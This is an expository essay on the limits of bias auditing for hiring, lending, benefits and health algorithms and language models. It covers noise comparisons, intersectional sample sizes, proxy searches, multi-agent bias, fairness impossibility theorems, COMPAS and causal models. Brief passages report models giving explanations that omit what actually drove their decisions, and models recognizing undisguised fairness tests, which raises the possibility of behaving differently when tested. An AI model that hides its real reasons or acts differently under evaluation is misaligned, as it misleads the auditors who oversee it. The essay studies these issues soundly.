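Some detectors report disparities that do not exist. A language model may give the same application different scores on different runs, so an auditor needs to know how much of a gap is noise. Suppose the auditor gives one application six names, one for each combination of three races and two sexes, and the scores range from 70 to 76. To measure the noise, the auditor submits one version twice and gets 72 and 75. The 6-point spread across names is twice the 3-point difference between runs, which looks like evidence of disparity.

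The comparison is faulty because the spread is the widest gap among the 15 pairs that six scores form, while the noise figure comes from a single pair. Similarly, two rolls of the same fair die differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by about 4.1.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, proved the general rule. If F(x) is the probability that one score is no higher than x, the expected spread of k scores is:

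E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the lowest and highest scores. It equals 1 minus the probability that all k scores are at or below x, minus the probability that all of them are above it. Both probabilities shrink as k grows, so the expected spread widens. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is about 2.25 times as wide. With ten groups, it would be 2.73 times as wide as with two.

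An auditor who divides the spread across six groups by the spread across two runs should expect a ratio of about 2.25 even when no disparity exists. Morla and colleagues reported a ratio of roughly 2.4 as substantial disparity in an earlier draft, but they now attribute it to this unequal comparison. Auditors can correct the error by comparing the spread across six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. In their new data, 32 of 40 results exceeded the noise level under the faulty comparison, but only 10 did under the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from a model that gave nearly identical results on every run, so the noise was too small for the ratios to mean much.

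The new data consist of 7,909 decisions on invented hiring, lending and medical triage cases. Three of the four models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B. Besides measuring the spread, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each set of six scores 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce average differences between groups as large as those they observed.

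Of 34 combinations of model, subject and prompt, four remained significant after correction for multiple tests, all of them in hiring. In all four, applications with white male names received the lowest average score, the reverse of what most name experiments set out to find. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was small, at 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, the yes-or-no decisions also fell below the four-fifths threshold, because the model advanced 50.0% of applications with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77.

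The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence, because shuffling the labels can show that they mattered but not which group is the extreme one, and each group had only five names. Two further hiring results narrowly missed significance. White male names scored lowest in one and Black male names in the other, which had the widest gap in the study. Two other combinations had spreads above the corrected noise level but no consistent order among the groups, so they look like scatter. A null result is only weak evidence against moderate effects, since the hiring tests had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a shift of half the noise level.

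Every condition in the benchmark is a single prompt, so none involves a running agent, despite the benchmark's name. One has the model imagine a debate between an advocate and a skeptic before answering. Another lets the model request more information, but it receives none and decides anyway. So the results can't show whether bias builds up when an agent uses tools or works through several steps.

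### Small groups and missing groups

A detector that tests race and sex separately can miss a disparity at their intersection. Suppose a system selects 60% of Black women, 60% of white men, 40% of Black men, and 40% of white women, with equal numbers in each group. The selection rate is 50% for each race and 50% for each sex, so both impact ratios are 1.00. Comparing the lowest and highest rates among the four groups gives a ratio of 0.67.

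Tests of language models show a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the best language model's lowest impact ratio was 0.809 by race, just above the threshold, but 0.620 for race and sex combined. The study ranks a purpose-built hiring product as fairer than any of the language models, so its results call for some caution. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model penalized only Black male candidates for a human resources job, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and needs follow-up.

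Testing every intersection can raise false alarms, because the groups soon become small. Suppose a system selects half of every group in the long run, and an auditor compares a group of 20 applicants with a very large one. About 13% of the time, the system will select seven or fewer of the 20 by chance, which puts the ratio of the small group's selection rate to the large group's below 0.8. With ten such groups, at least one will fall below that threshold about three times in four.

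Adding a significance test removes most of these false alarms, but it also misses real gaps. z reaches 1.96 only if the system selects five or fewer of the 20. If its true selection rate for that group were 35%, a ratio of 0.70, the test would detect the gap only about one time in four. Ferrara calls the range in which the data cannot show whether a disparity exists a "no-power zone", and proposes that auditors calculate the smallest disparity detectable at each group size.

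Many audits leave out some groups. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a recent audit of hiring models, covers gender, ethnicity and origin but not disability, religion, social class or combinations of characteristics. AgentFairBench has no age, disability or Asian category. Names are a convenient way to suggest an applicant's race and sex, but they can't suggest that the applicant uses a wheelchair. An employer's own records have similar gaps if the employer never asked about a characteristic or applicants declined to answer.

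An audit's recommendation can change even when no demographic labels are missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, built an audit that compares several methods of reducing bias and recommends one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random sample changed it in 53.8%. An auditor who saw only the first figure would have blamed missing data for instability that also occurs with complete data.

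This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the full set to measure how each group fared. A real auditor without labels could not make that measurement.

### Cues and proxies outside the test

Since a matched-pair test covers only the features that someone thought to change, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. Their method works as follows:

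1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, it writes pairs of applications in which the feature is more or less prominent, and another model discards pairs that also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the feature shifts its decisions.
4. The method drops any feature that the tested model regularly cites as a reason, because the aim is to find influences that the model leaves unmentioned.

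Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models and three tasks. It again found race and gender effects, mostly in favor of women and minority applicants, but also effects that a standard audit would not have looked for. One model favored job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points, although the job description did not mention languages. Others favored loan applicants with better English or a more formal tone by up to 4.8 points.

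Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed these effects. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only about an eighth of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

To test their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize particular features. The method detected 85% of these planted biases. It cannot detect the influence of a feature that no one proposes testing, and it was not designed to judge whether an influence is improper. For example, good English might be irrelevant to a loan but necessary for some jobs.

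A model may also treat people evenly when a test states their group but less evenly when it has to infer the group. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday dilemmas in which one option was better for the person described. One version of the prompt stated the race and gender of the people involved, and another made the model deduce them from a logic puzzle. Removing the labels increased decisions that turned against the person by 4.4 percentage points and decisions that turned in the person's favor by 0.9 points. The models in the main analysis solved more than 90% of the hardest puzzles, so wrong guesses about identity do not explain the shift.

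That experiment is good evidence that labeled tests can overstate how well a model will behave. It is weaker evidence of disparity between groups, because every gender and racial group fared worse, including men and White people. The findings are also limited because three models shifted in the opposite direction and few real decisions begin with a logic puzzle.

Other research points to a similar gap between tests and behavior. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes experiments by Bai and colleagues in which most models that passed explicit bias tests still produced stereotyped word associations, though producing such associations is not the same as making biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions that worked in simplified hiring tests stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

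One explanation is that models recognize a test and change their behavior. Vohra and Ravikiran also asked their models what the ranking requests were for. The models labeled the undisguised comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, and the disguised ones 2% of the time. The disguised comparisons had shown no significant racial difference, so a model that recognizes a test would not necessarily show bias if the test were disguised.

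### Bias among interacting agents

Some systems pass a case between several language models, or have them debate it until they agree. Testing each model separately may not predict how the group will behave. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) put models into groups of three and asked them to predict people's incomes or credit risk. The models exchanged answers and reasons for up to five rounds. The researchers measured bias in several ways, including the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and predictions for women.

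| Income prediction | Accuracy gap of each model alone | Gap after discussion, in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| First group of models | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Second group of models | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |

Discussion produced a larger gap than any of the three models had alone in the first group, and a smaller one in the second. Across all 20 groups of models, the median change in the accuracy gap was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and gaps on some other measures grew up to tenfold.

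The largest of these increases need careful interpretation, because a tiny gap can grow tenfold and still be small. The income tests also used only 488 people, so a few changed decisions could account for the difference between 0.115 and 0.133. An auditor who tests three models separately has still not tested the system they form, and this practical conclusion depends less on the exact figures.

Other experiments found more consistent growth in bias, although they used different tasks and measures. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), bias increased along chains of agents, and the agent that summarized the discussion was more biased than the one that began it. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that communication between agents amplified stereotypes more than threefold in some settings, and that dense or competitive communication generally made stereotyping worse.

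The design of the system can also reduce bias. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers deliberately exposed agents to bias. Exposing several at once produced more bias than exposing any one of them. When they exposed only one agent, adding a conventional statistical predictor greatly reduced the resulting bias. When they exposed all the agents, the agents disagreed with the predictor more often, and those disagreements went to a judge that was also biased.

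### What better data and finer tests would fix

Several of these gaps are mostly faults of early detectors, which better data and finer tests would largely remove.

| Gap | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Totals that hide differences between jobs | Testing each position | Positions with too few applicants |
| Comparing six groups with two runs | Comparing six groups with six runs | Nothing, for this error |
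| Bias among interacting agents | Testing the assembled system | A new test whenever a part changes |
| Rejection by every employer | Linking records across employers | Privacy limits and employers that share nothing |
| Unrecorded groups | Asking applicants | People who decline, and characteristics nobody asked about |
| Intersections of groups | More applicants, or invented pairs | Real outcomes in very small groups |
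| Unlisted proxies | Automated search | Features that the search does not propose |
| Different behavior without labels | Varying how the test conveys identity | Cues that nobody tried |

Pooling, faulty noise comparisons and tests of separate agents are errors of method. An auditor who knows about them can avoid them with modest extra effort, and software could apply the better method automatically. These errors are evidence that the first premise describes many current audits, but not that it describes a permanent limit on detection.

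Small samples are harder to overcome. Two sexes, six racial groups, four age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 96 combinations. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, which would leave about 25 in each combination even if every applicant answered every question and the groups were equal in size. In a matched-pair test, an auditor can invent as many applicants as the budget allows, but the results show only how the system responds to particular cues, not how it treats real applicants.

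With so few real applicants, an auditor has to choose between more false alarms and more missed disparities. A finer test may ease this tradeoff, but someone still has to decide which error is worse. A false alarm may mean an investigation for the employer, while a missed disparity leaves the rejected applicants with no remedy.

The list of possible groups, cues and proxies is open-ended, so no audit can certify that it has tested them all. Some facts also can't be learned from any test, such as how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

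A recruiter reading the files would not necessarily find what the detector missed. People can help more by suggesting what to test. For example, a charity may know which questions cause problems for applicants with a particular disability. Arcuschin and colleagues' search method accepts suggestions from both people and a language model, and they propose adding expert advice to improve its coverage.

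## Why fairness measures conflict and someone must choose

An auditor with complete records and large groups would still have to decide which rates to compare. The second premise of the argument for human judgment is that fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, so choosing a measure means choosing whom to protect. The conflict follows from simple arithmetic, but critics dispute how much it matters in practice and whether fairness requires all of these measures.

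### Four measures and the complaints they answer

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to predict which claims contain an overpayment, and investigates every claim the software flags. Most disputes about such a system involve four measures.

| Measure | What has to match across groups | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all claimants whom the software leaves alone | The agency investigates my group more than others. |
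| Equal false positive rates | Among people with correct claims, the share flagged | The agency investigates more of the people in my group who did nothing wrong. |
| Equal true positive rates | Among people with overpaid claims, the share flagged | The software misses more of the other group's overpayments. |
| Equal precision | Among flagged people, the share with an overpayment | A flag against someone in my group is more often a mistake. |

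The true positive rate is the share of people with the predicted property whom the system flags. In hiring, where being flagged helps the applicant, equalizing this rate across groups addresses a familiar complaint, that the employer passes over a larger share of suitable people in one group than in another.

The right fairness measure depends partly on the setting. One measure is equal selection rates, which the four-fifths rule applies loosely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group, even a flawless predictor will flag that group more often.

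### Why equal precision leads to unequal false positives

Chouldechova's main result is an equation linking three of these rates to the base rate. In a group of N claimants with base rate p, pN claims contain an overpayment and (1 − p)N do not.

1. The number of correct flags is the true positive rate × pN.
2. Precision is the correct share of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones.
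3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates have to differ. This is true of any yes-or-no prediction because it follows arithmetically from the four cells of the prediction table.

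| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Overpaid claims | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (true positive rate 60%) | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged (precision 60%) | 80 | 160 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% |

The software is equally precise and thorough in both groups, but someone with a correct claim is 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation in group 2 as in group 1. This is because group 2 has twice as many wrong flags and fewer people with correct claims.

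The agency could require a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, which allows only 60 wrong flags in group 2. If precision stays at 60%, the software would also make 90 correct flags, finding 22.5% of group 2's overpayments and missing the other 310. To keep finding 60% of the group's overpayments, it would need a precision of 80% in group 2. That would require a better predictor, and a flag would then be stronger evidence against someone in group 2 than against someone in group 1. The agency could also equalize the false positive rates by flagging more people in group 1, which would raise the number of wrong flags there from 80 to about 213.

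### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

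| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, accused ProPublica of faulty statistics. Each side was right by its own measure. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with such a score reoffended.

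The equation shows how much of the gap came from the base rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a precision of 61.4% and a true positive rate of 62.6%. With those figures in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual 21.

The base rates were also doubtful. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed precision but had little effect on the false positive rates. A new arrest is also an imperfect sign of a new crime. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a system that predicts arrests with equal error rates across groups is equally accurate at predicting policing.

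### The theorem for risk scores

Many systems give a probability, and someone else decides what to do with it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for such scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the predicted property, and so on for every score.
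- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

A score can be both calibrated within each group and balanced for people with and without the property only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Suppose x is the average score of people who have the property and y is the average score of people who lack it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, and calibration makes that average equal to p. Rearranging gives p(1 − x + y) = y. Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if both sides are zero, so y = 0 and x = 1. The score must therefore predict perfectly, giving 1 to everyone with the property and 0 to everyone else.

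Kleinberg and colleagues note that this argument applies equally whether people or software assign the scores. If the agency replaced its software with caseworkers who estimated the same risks, the conflict would remain and be harder to measure. The second premise is therefore no reason to prefer human predictions to automated ones.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness there is to distribute. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. Two kinds of unfairness, imbalance and miscalibration within groups, then add up to a fixed total:

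imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

The difference in group share is one group's share of the people who have the property minus its share of the people who lack it. In the benefits example, group 2 accounts for 66.7% of overpaid claims and 42.9% of correct ones. If flagged people score 0.6 and everyone else scores 0.17, the mean squared error is also about 0.17, and imbalance and miscalibration total about 0.04. Roughly 30% of that total is imbalance, because people with correct claims have higher average scores in group 2 than in group 1. The other 70% is miscalibration among people the software did not flag, who all score 0.17 although 10% of those in group 1 and 26.7% of those in group 2 have an overpayment.

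An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on benchmark data, many fairness methods mostly made this exchange, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness. A more accurate score reduces the total. But because the total is a net figure, a gap against a group in one place can cancel a gap in its favor elsewhere, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps.

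Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. The share of a group that the software flags is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares can match only if the software flags correct claims as often as overpaid ones, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates. If base rates are 20 points apart and the software flags overpaid claims 50 points more often than correct ones, the two gaps must add up to at least 10 points.

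Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of measures can certify a system as fair. If the data on two groups differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference. The result is weaker than it sounds, because they count every difference as a violation, including those nobody would have reason to complain about.

### Accepting near-equality

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organizations demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined whether false positive rates, false negative rates and precision can all match across groups to within a few points. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups, using real data on exams, loans, health, employment and similar subjects. In 29 of them, they found a selection of people that approximately met all three conditions.

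Whether near-equality was feasible depended on how close the base rates were to 50%, not only on the gap between them. In one task, base rates differed by up to 20.6 points across racial groups, but near-equality was still feasible over a wide range of selection sizes because the rates were fairly close to 50%. In another, it was infeasible with rates of 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men. Dividing people by race and sex together can only widen the largest base-rate gap or leave it unchanged, and a wider gap makes near-equality harder to reach.

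These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a working system could find them. The researchers' program made its selection using each person's true outcome, whereas a benefits agency must act before it knows that outcome. Bell and colleagues leave finding such models to later work.

At its current level of accuracy, the benefits agency could not resolve the conflict by settling for near-equality. Suppose it allows a five-point difference between groups in both precision and the true positive rate, keeps both averages at 60%, and uses those differences to bring the false positive rates as close together as possible. The false positive rates would still be 11.5% and 23%. If average precision rose to 80%, the same allowances would bring them to 4.5% and 8.1%, within five points of each other. The conflict is therefore a matter of degree. An accurate system used on groups with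 similar base rates may involve no important trade-off, but someone still has to decide whether five points is close enough.

Penn and Patty (*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, 2026) remove the conflict by changing the base rates. If people respond to incentives, an institution can first equalize its error rates, partly by randomizing some decisions, and then adjust penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. Once the base rates are equal, precision can be equal too. However, the same finding may then carry a larger fine in one group than in the other. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept. Fines that varied by race would be much harder to defend. The institution no longer has to choose between error rates, but it must decide whether equal findings should have equal consequences.

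### Whether fairness requires these measures at all

A more basic objection is that some of the measures may have little to do with fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues this about equal false positive rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a thought experiment about coins to extend the objection to almost every measure in use.

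Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the room, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Suppose the coins land as their labels would lead one to expect:

| | Room A | Room B |
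|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, but all four measures differ between the rooms because Room A has more coins that are easy to predict. If the algorithm is fair, fairness does not require any of the four to be equal across groups. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions of fairness.

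Hedden acknowledges that the example is unlike COMPAS. Nobody has suffered oppression for being in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects both people's circumstances and the data about them. Hedden also allows that a gap can be evidence of unfairness even when it is not itself unfair. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a reply to Hedden accepts that the measures are not necessary for every system but argues that some may be necessary for the kinds most widely used today.

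The coin example shows that a gap in one of these measures does not prove that a prediction is unfair. This weakens ProPublica's argument and any defense of COMPAS that relies on equal precision instead of calibration. But calibration alone is a weak standard. The benefits agency could give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.2 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.4. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though they depended only on group membership. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

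The coin example is also about predictions, but the agency has to decide whom to investigate. Hedden suggests that the best remedy for an unjust result may be to change how people act on a fair prediction, perhaps by using different risk thresholds for different groups. So even someone who accepts his whole argument has to choose the thresholds.

### Fixing the measure by law

A legislature could choose a fairness measure once, so that officials and engineers didn't have to choose one for each system. New York City has partly done so by requiring audits to compare selection rates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires bias detection without naming a measure, and that Colorado's law required reasonable care without defining it. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a legal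 duty of fairness remains underspecified until someone chooses a criterion, explains what it sacrifices and lets the people affected contest it.

When a legislature fixes the fairness measure, companies know in advance what they must test and cannot pick whichever measure makes their product look best. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to individual reviewers, who might each apply a different measure. But the legislature still has to choose the measure, even if it does so early and for many systems at once.

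Using a single measure for every purpose would also work badly. Smola and Smola suggest that courts may have most reason to equalize error rates, and employers to equalize selection rates. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) proposes first deciding what fairness means in a given context, then deriving the measure from that. For example, a lender whose view of justice gives priority to the worst-off might compare the errors that harm applicants most. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but people with different views of justice may still choose different measures.

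### Groups, thresholds and tolerances

People who agree on a fairness measure still have to make other decisions, such as which groups to compare, including intersections such as Black women, and whether to compare rates by subtraction or division. If 10% of men and 5% of women are accepted for one job, and 90% of men and 80% of women are accepted for another, the second job has the larger difference but the first has the worse ratio. Ferrara cites research showing that the two methods produce different lists of the worst-affected groups.

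The threshold for acting on a score also matters. When ProPublica counted only high scores, rather than medium and high ones, as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged, instead of about twice as likely. The best threshold depends on how the harm of missing a reoffender compares with the harm of wrongly flagging someone, and no fairness measure determines that. If a miss is c times as bad, total expected harm is lowest when the court flags everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c that range from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the threshold at 28% or at about 6%.

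How large a gap to tolerate is just as unsettled. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) finds no unified standard, although many auditors treat an impact ratio above 0.8 as fair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) add in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that the right test depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor who formally declares a violation needs strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, while an auditor looking for early warnings should accept more false alarms to miss fewer problems.

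In the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates was 21.4 points, and a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the underlying gap was at least 18.8. An auditor with a tolerance of 15 points could therefore declare a violation. If the tolerance were 20 points, the same data would be too weak to establish a violation, although they might justify a warning.

People who have to make these decisions do not settle on a single rule. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked participants to match fairness measures to personal features and set thresholds for them. Of the 26 participants who focused on fair outcomes, only six used the same measure or combination of measures for every feature they selected.

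Software can help them by calculating which tolerances can be met together. The method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) takes a user's tolerances for several measures and looks for a system that meets them all. If there is none, it loosens the tolerances together by the smallest amount that works. The user still has to decide whether to loosen one and hold another fixed instead. For example, the benefits agency could accept a wider gap in wrongful investigations to keep precision equal.

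## Why a disparity shows neither its cause nor its wrongness

Suppose the benefits agency has chosen a fairness measure, the groups to compare and a tolerance, and the detector finds a gap outside that tolerance. The third premise of the argument for human judgment is that the agency cannot tell from the size of the gap what caused it or whether it is wrong.

### Five causes of the same gap

In the hiring example, the system recommended 60% of group A and 45% of group B. At least five causes could produce that gap, and each needs a different fix.

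| Cause | How it could arise | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The developer trained the system mostly on group A, so it misreads group B's answers | Collect more data on group B |
| Biased labels | The system learned from managers who rated group B's work too low | Find a fairer record of the work |
| A badly chosen target | The system predicts who will work the most overtime, but the employer needs people who work well | Predict something else |
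| A proxy | The system marks down a hobby that is more common in group B and irrelevant to the job | Remove the feature and look for others that carry the same information |
| A real difference in circumstances | Fewer members of group B hold a license that the job requires | Leave the software alone, and perhaps pay for training |

A fix for one cause can fail if the disparity has a different cause. If the system was trained on too few members of group B, more data on the group would help. But if managers had underrated group B, the new data would contain more of their unfair ratings, and the system would learn the prejudice more precisely. Causes can also combine. Missing licenses might account for 10 points of the gap and unfair ratings for the other 5, but the detector would report only the 15-point total.

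### Two lenders with identical records

Studying the records more closely cannot always reveal the cause of a disparity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They describe two scenarios that look very different in terms of fairness but produce the same data on groups, scores and outcomes. Both can be illustrated with examples from lending.

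The first lender measures each applicant's past financial activity, which reflects whether the person will repay and is otherwise unrelated to group. Members of group A repay more often, so the lender adds a point to their scores and subtracts a point from group B's. The second lender scores applicants on wealth alone. Repayment among these applicants depends only on wealth, and group A is wealthier on average.

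Many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. With the numbers that Hardt and colleagues chose, the records match exactly:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicant with a score of 1.5 | Financial activity 0.5, plus 1 for the group | Wealth 1.5 |
| Group B applicant with a score of 1.5 | Financial activity 2.5, minus 1 for the group | Wealth 1.5 |
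| Chance that either applicant repays | 95% | 95% |
| Share of group A that repays | 88% | 88% |
| Share of group B that repays | 12% | 12% |

In both cases, the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2 × score)), and each group's scores have the same spread. An auditor who sees only groups, scores and repayments could not tell the two lenders' files apart. Any test on those files, whether of selection rates, error rates, precision or calibration, must therefore flag both lenders or neither.

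Both lenders would also make the same correction to equalize the true and false positive rates, subtracting a point from group A's scores and adding a point to group B's. This would remove the profiling from the first lender's scores, leaving only financial activity, but it would add an adjustment for group membership to the second lender's scores, which had none. Hardt and colleagues call the second lender's adjustment "corrective discrimination".

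The exact match depends on carefully chosen numbers, and two real lenders would rarely produce it. But an auditor has to work out from a single file which kind of lender produced it, and the proof shows that the file alone may not be enough to tell.

An auditor who can submit invented applications can do better. If the auditor changed only the applicant's group, the first lender's score would move by two points and the second lender's would stay the same. The proof therefore limits group tests more than matched-pair tests. But the first lender might use a stand-in for group, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, and the auditor would have to think of changing that.

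Even seeing every feature in the records is not enough to establish what causes a disparity. Suppose a file lists each person's group, financial activity and wealth, and wealth always equals financial activity plus or minus one point, depending on the group. The same records could arise whether or not wealth determines repayment. Hardt and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to know what the features mean or make assumptions about what causes what.

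### What causal models add

A causal model makes such assumptions explicit in a diagram, where each variable is a point and an arrow means that one variable affects another. Kusner and Loftus explain its use in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in a university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

In one example, a causal diagram of work visa decisions shows an applicant's country affecting both religion and the decision, with religion and type of work also affecting the decision. An auditor can then ask whether a particular applicant would have received a visa if he or she had been Christian, which a table of rates cannot show. A system is counterfactually fair if its output would stay the same whatever the person's religion. According to the diagram, a system that considered only type of work would meet this standard.

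That result depends on the diagram having no arrow from religion to type of work. If religion affected which jobs people could get, it would influence the decision through type of work, and the system would fail. We can't always tell from the data whether the arrow belongs there. Kusner and Loftus note that without further assumptions, data from their visa diagram could look identical to data from one in which religion had no effect on the decision.

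Experiments can test some causal links. A lender could give money to randomly chosen borrowers and see whether they repay more often, which would help distinguish the two lending scenarios. But few features are as easy to change as the name on an application, and some, such as a person's childhood, can't be changed at all. Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments can therefore underestimate discrimination, and they recommend drawing on social scientists and the people affected.

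Some influences, such as racism among jurors, are impossible to measure, but a researcher can still calculate how much a conclusion would change under different assumptions about them. For example, a study might estimate how much a good lawyer reduces the chance of a guilty verdict, then repeat the estimate assuming mild, moderate and severe jury racism. The missing measurement matters less if the conclusion holds even in the worst case, but the data are not enough to support a conclusion that reverses.

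A causal model shows each assumed cause as an arrow in a diagram, so critics can challenge the assumptions one at a time. Software can work out what a diagram implies and search for diagrams that fit the data. When several fit, choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had enough information to trace a real disparity to its cause. They studied commercial software that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

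The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's risk score for a given year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

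Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with medical records. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

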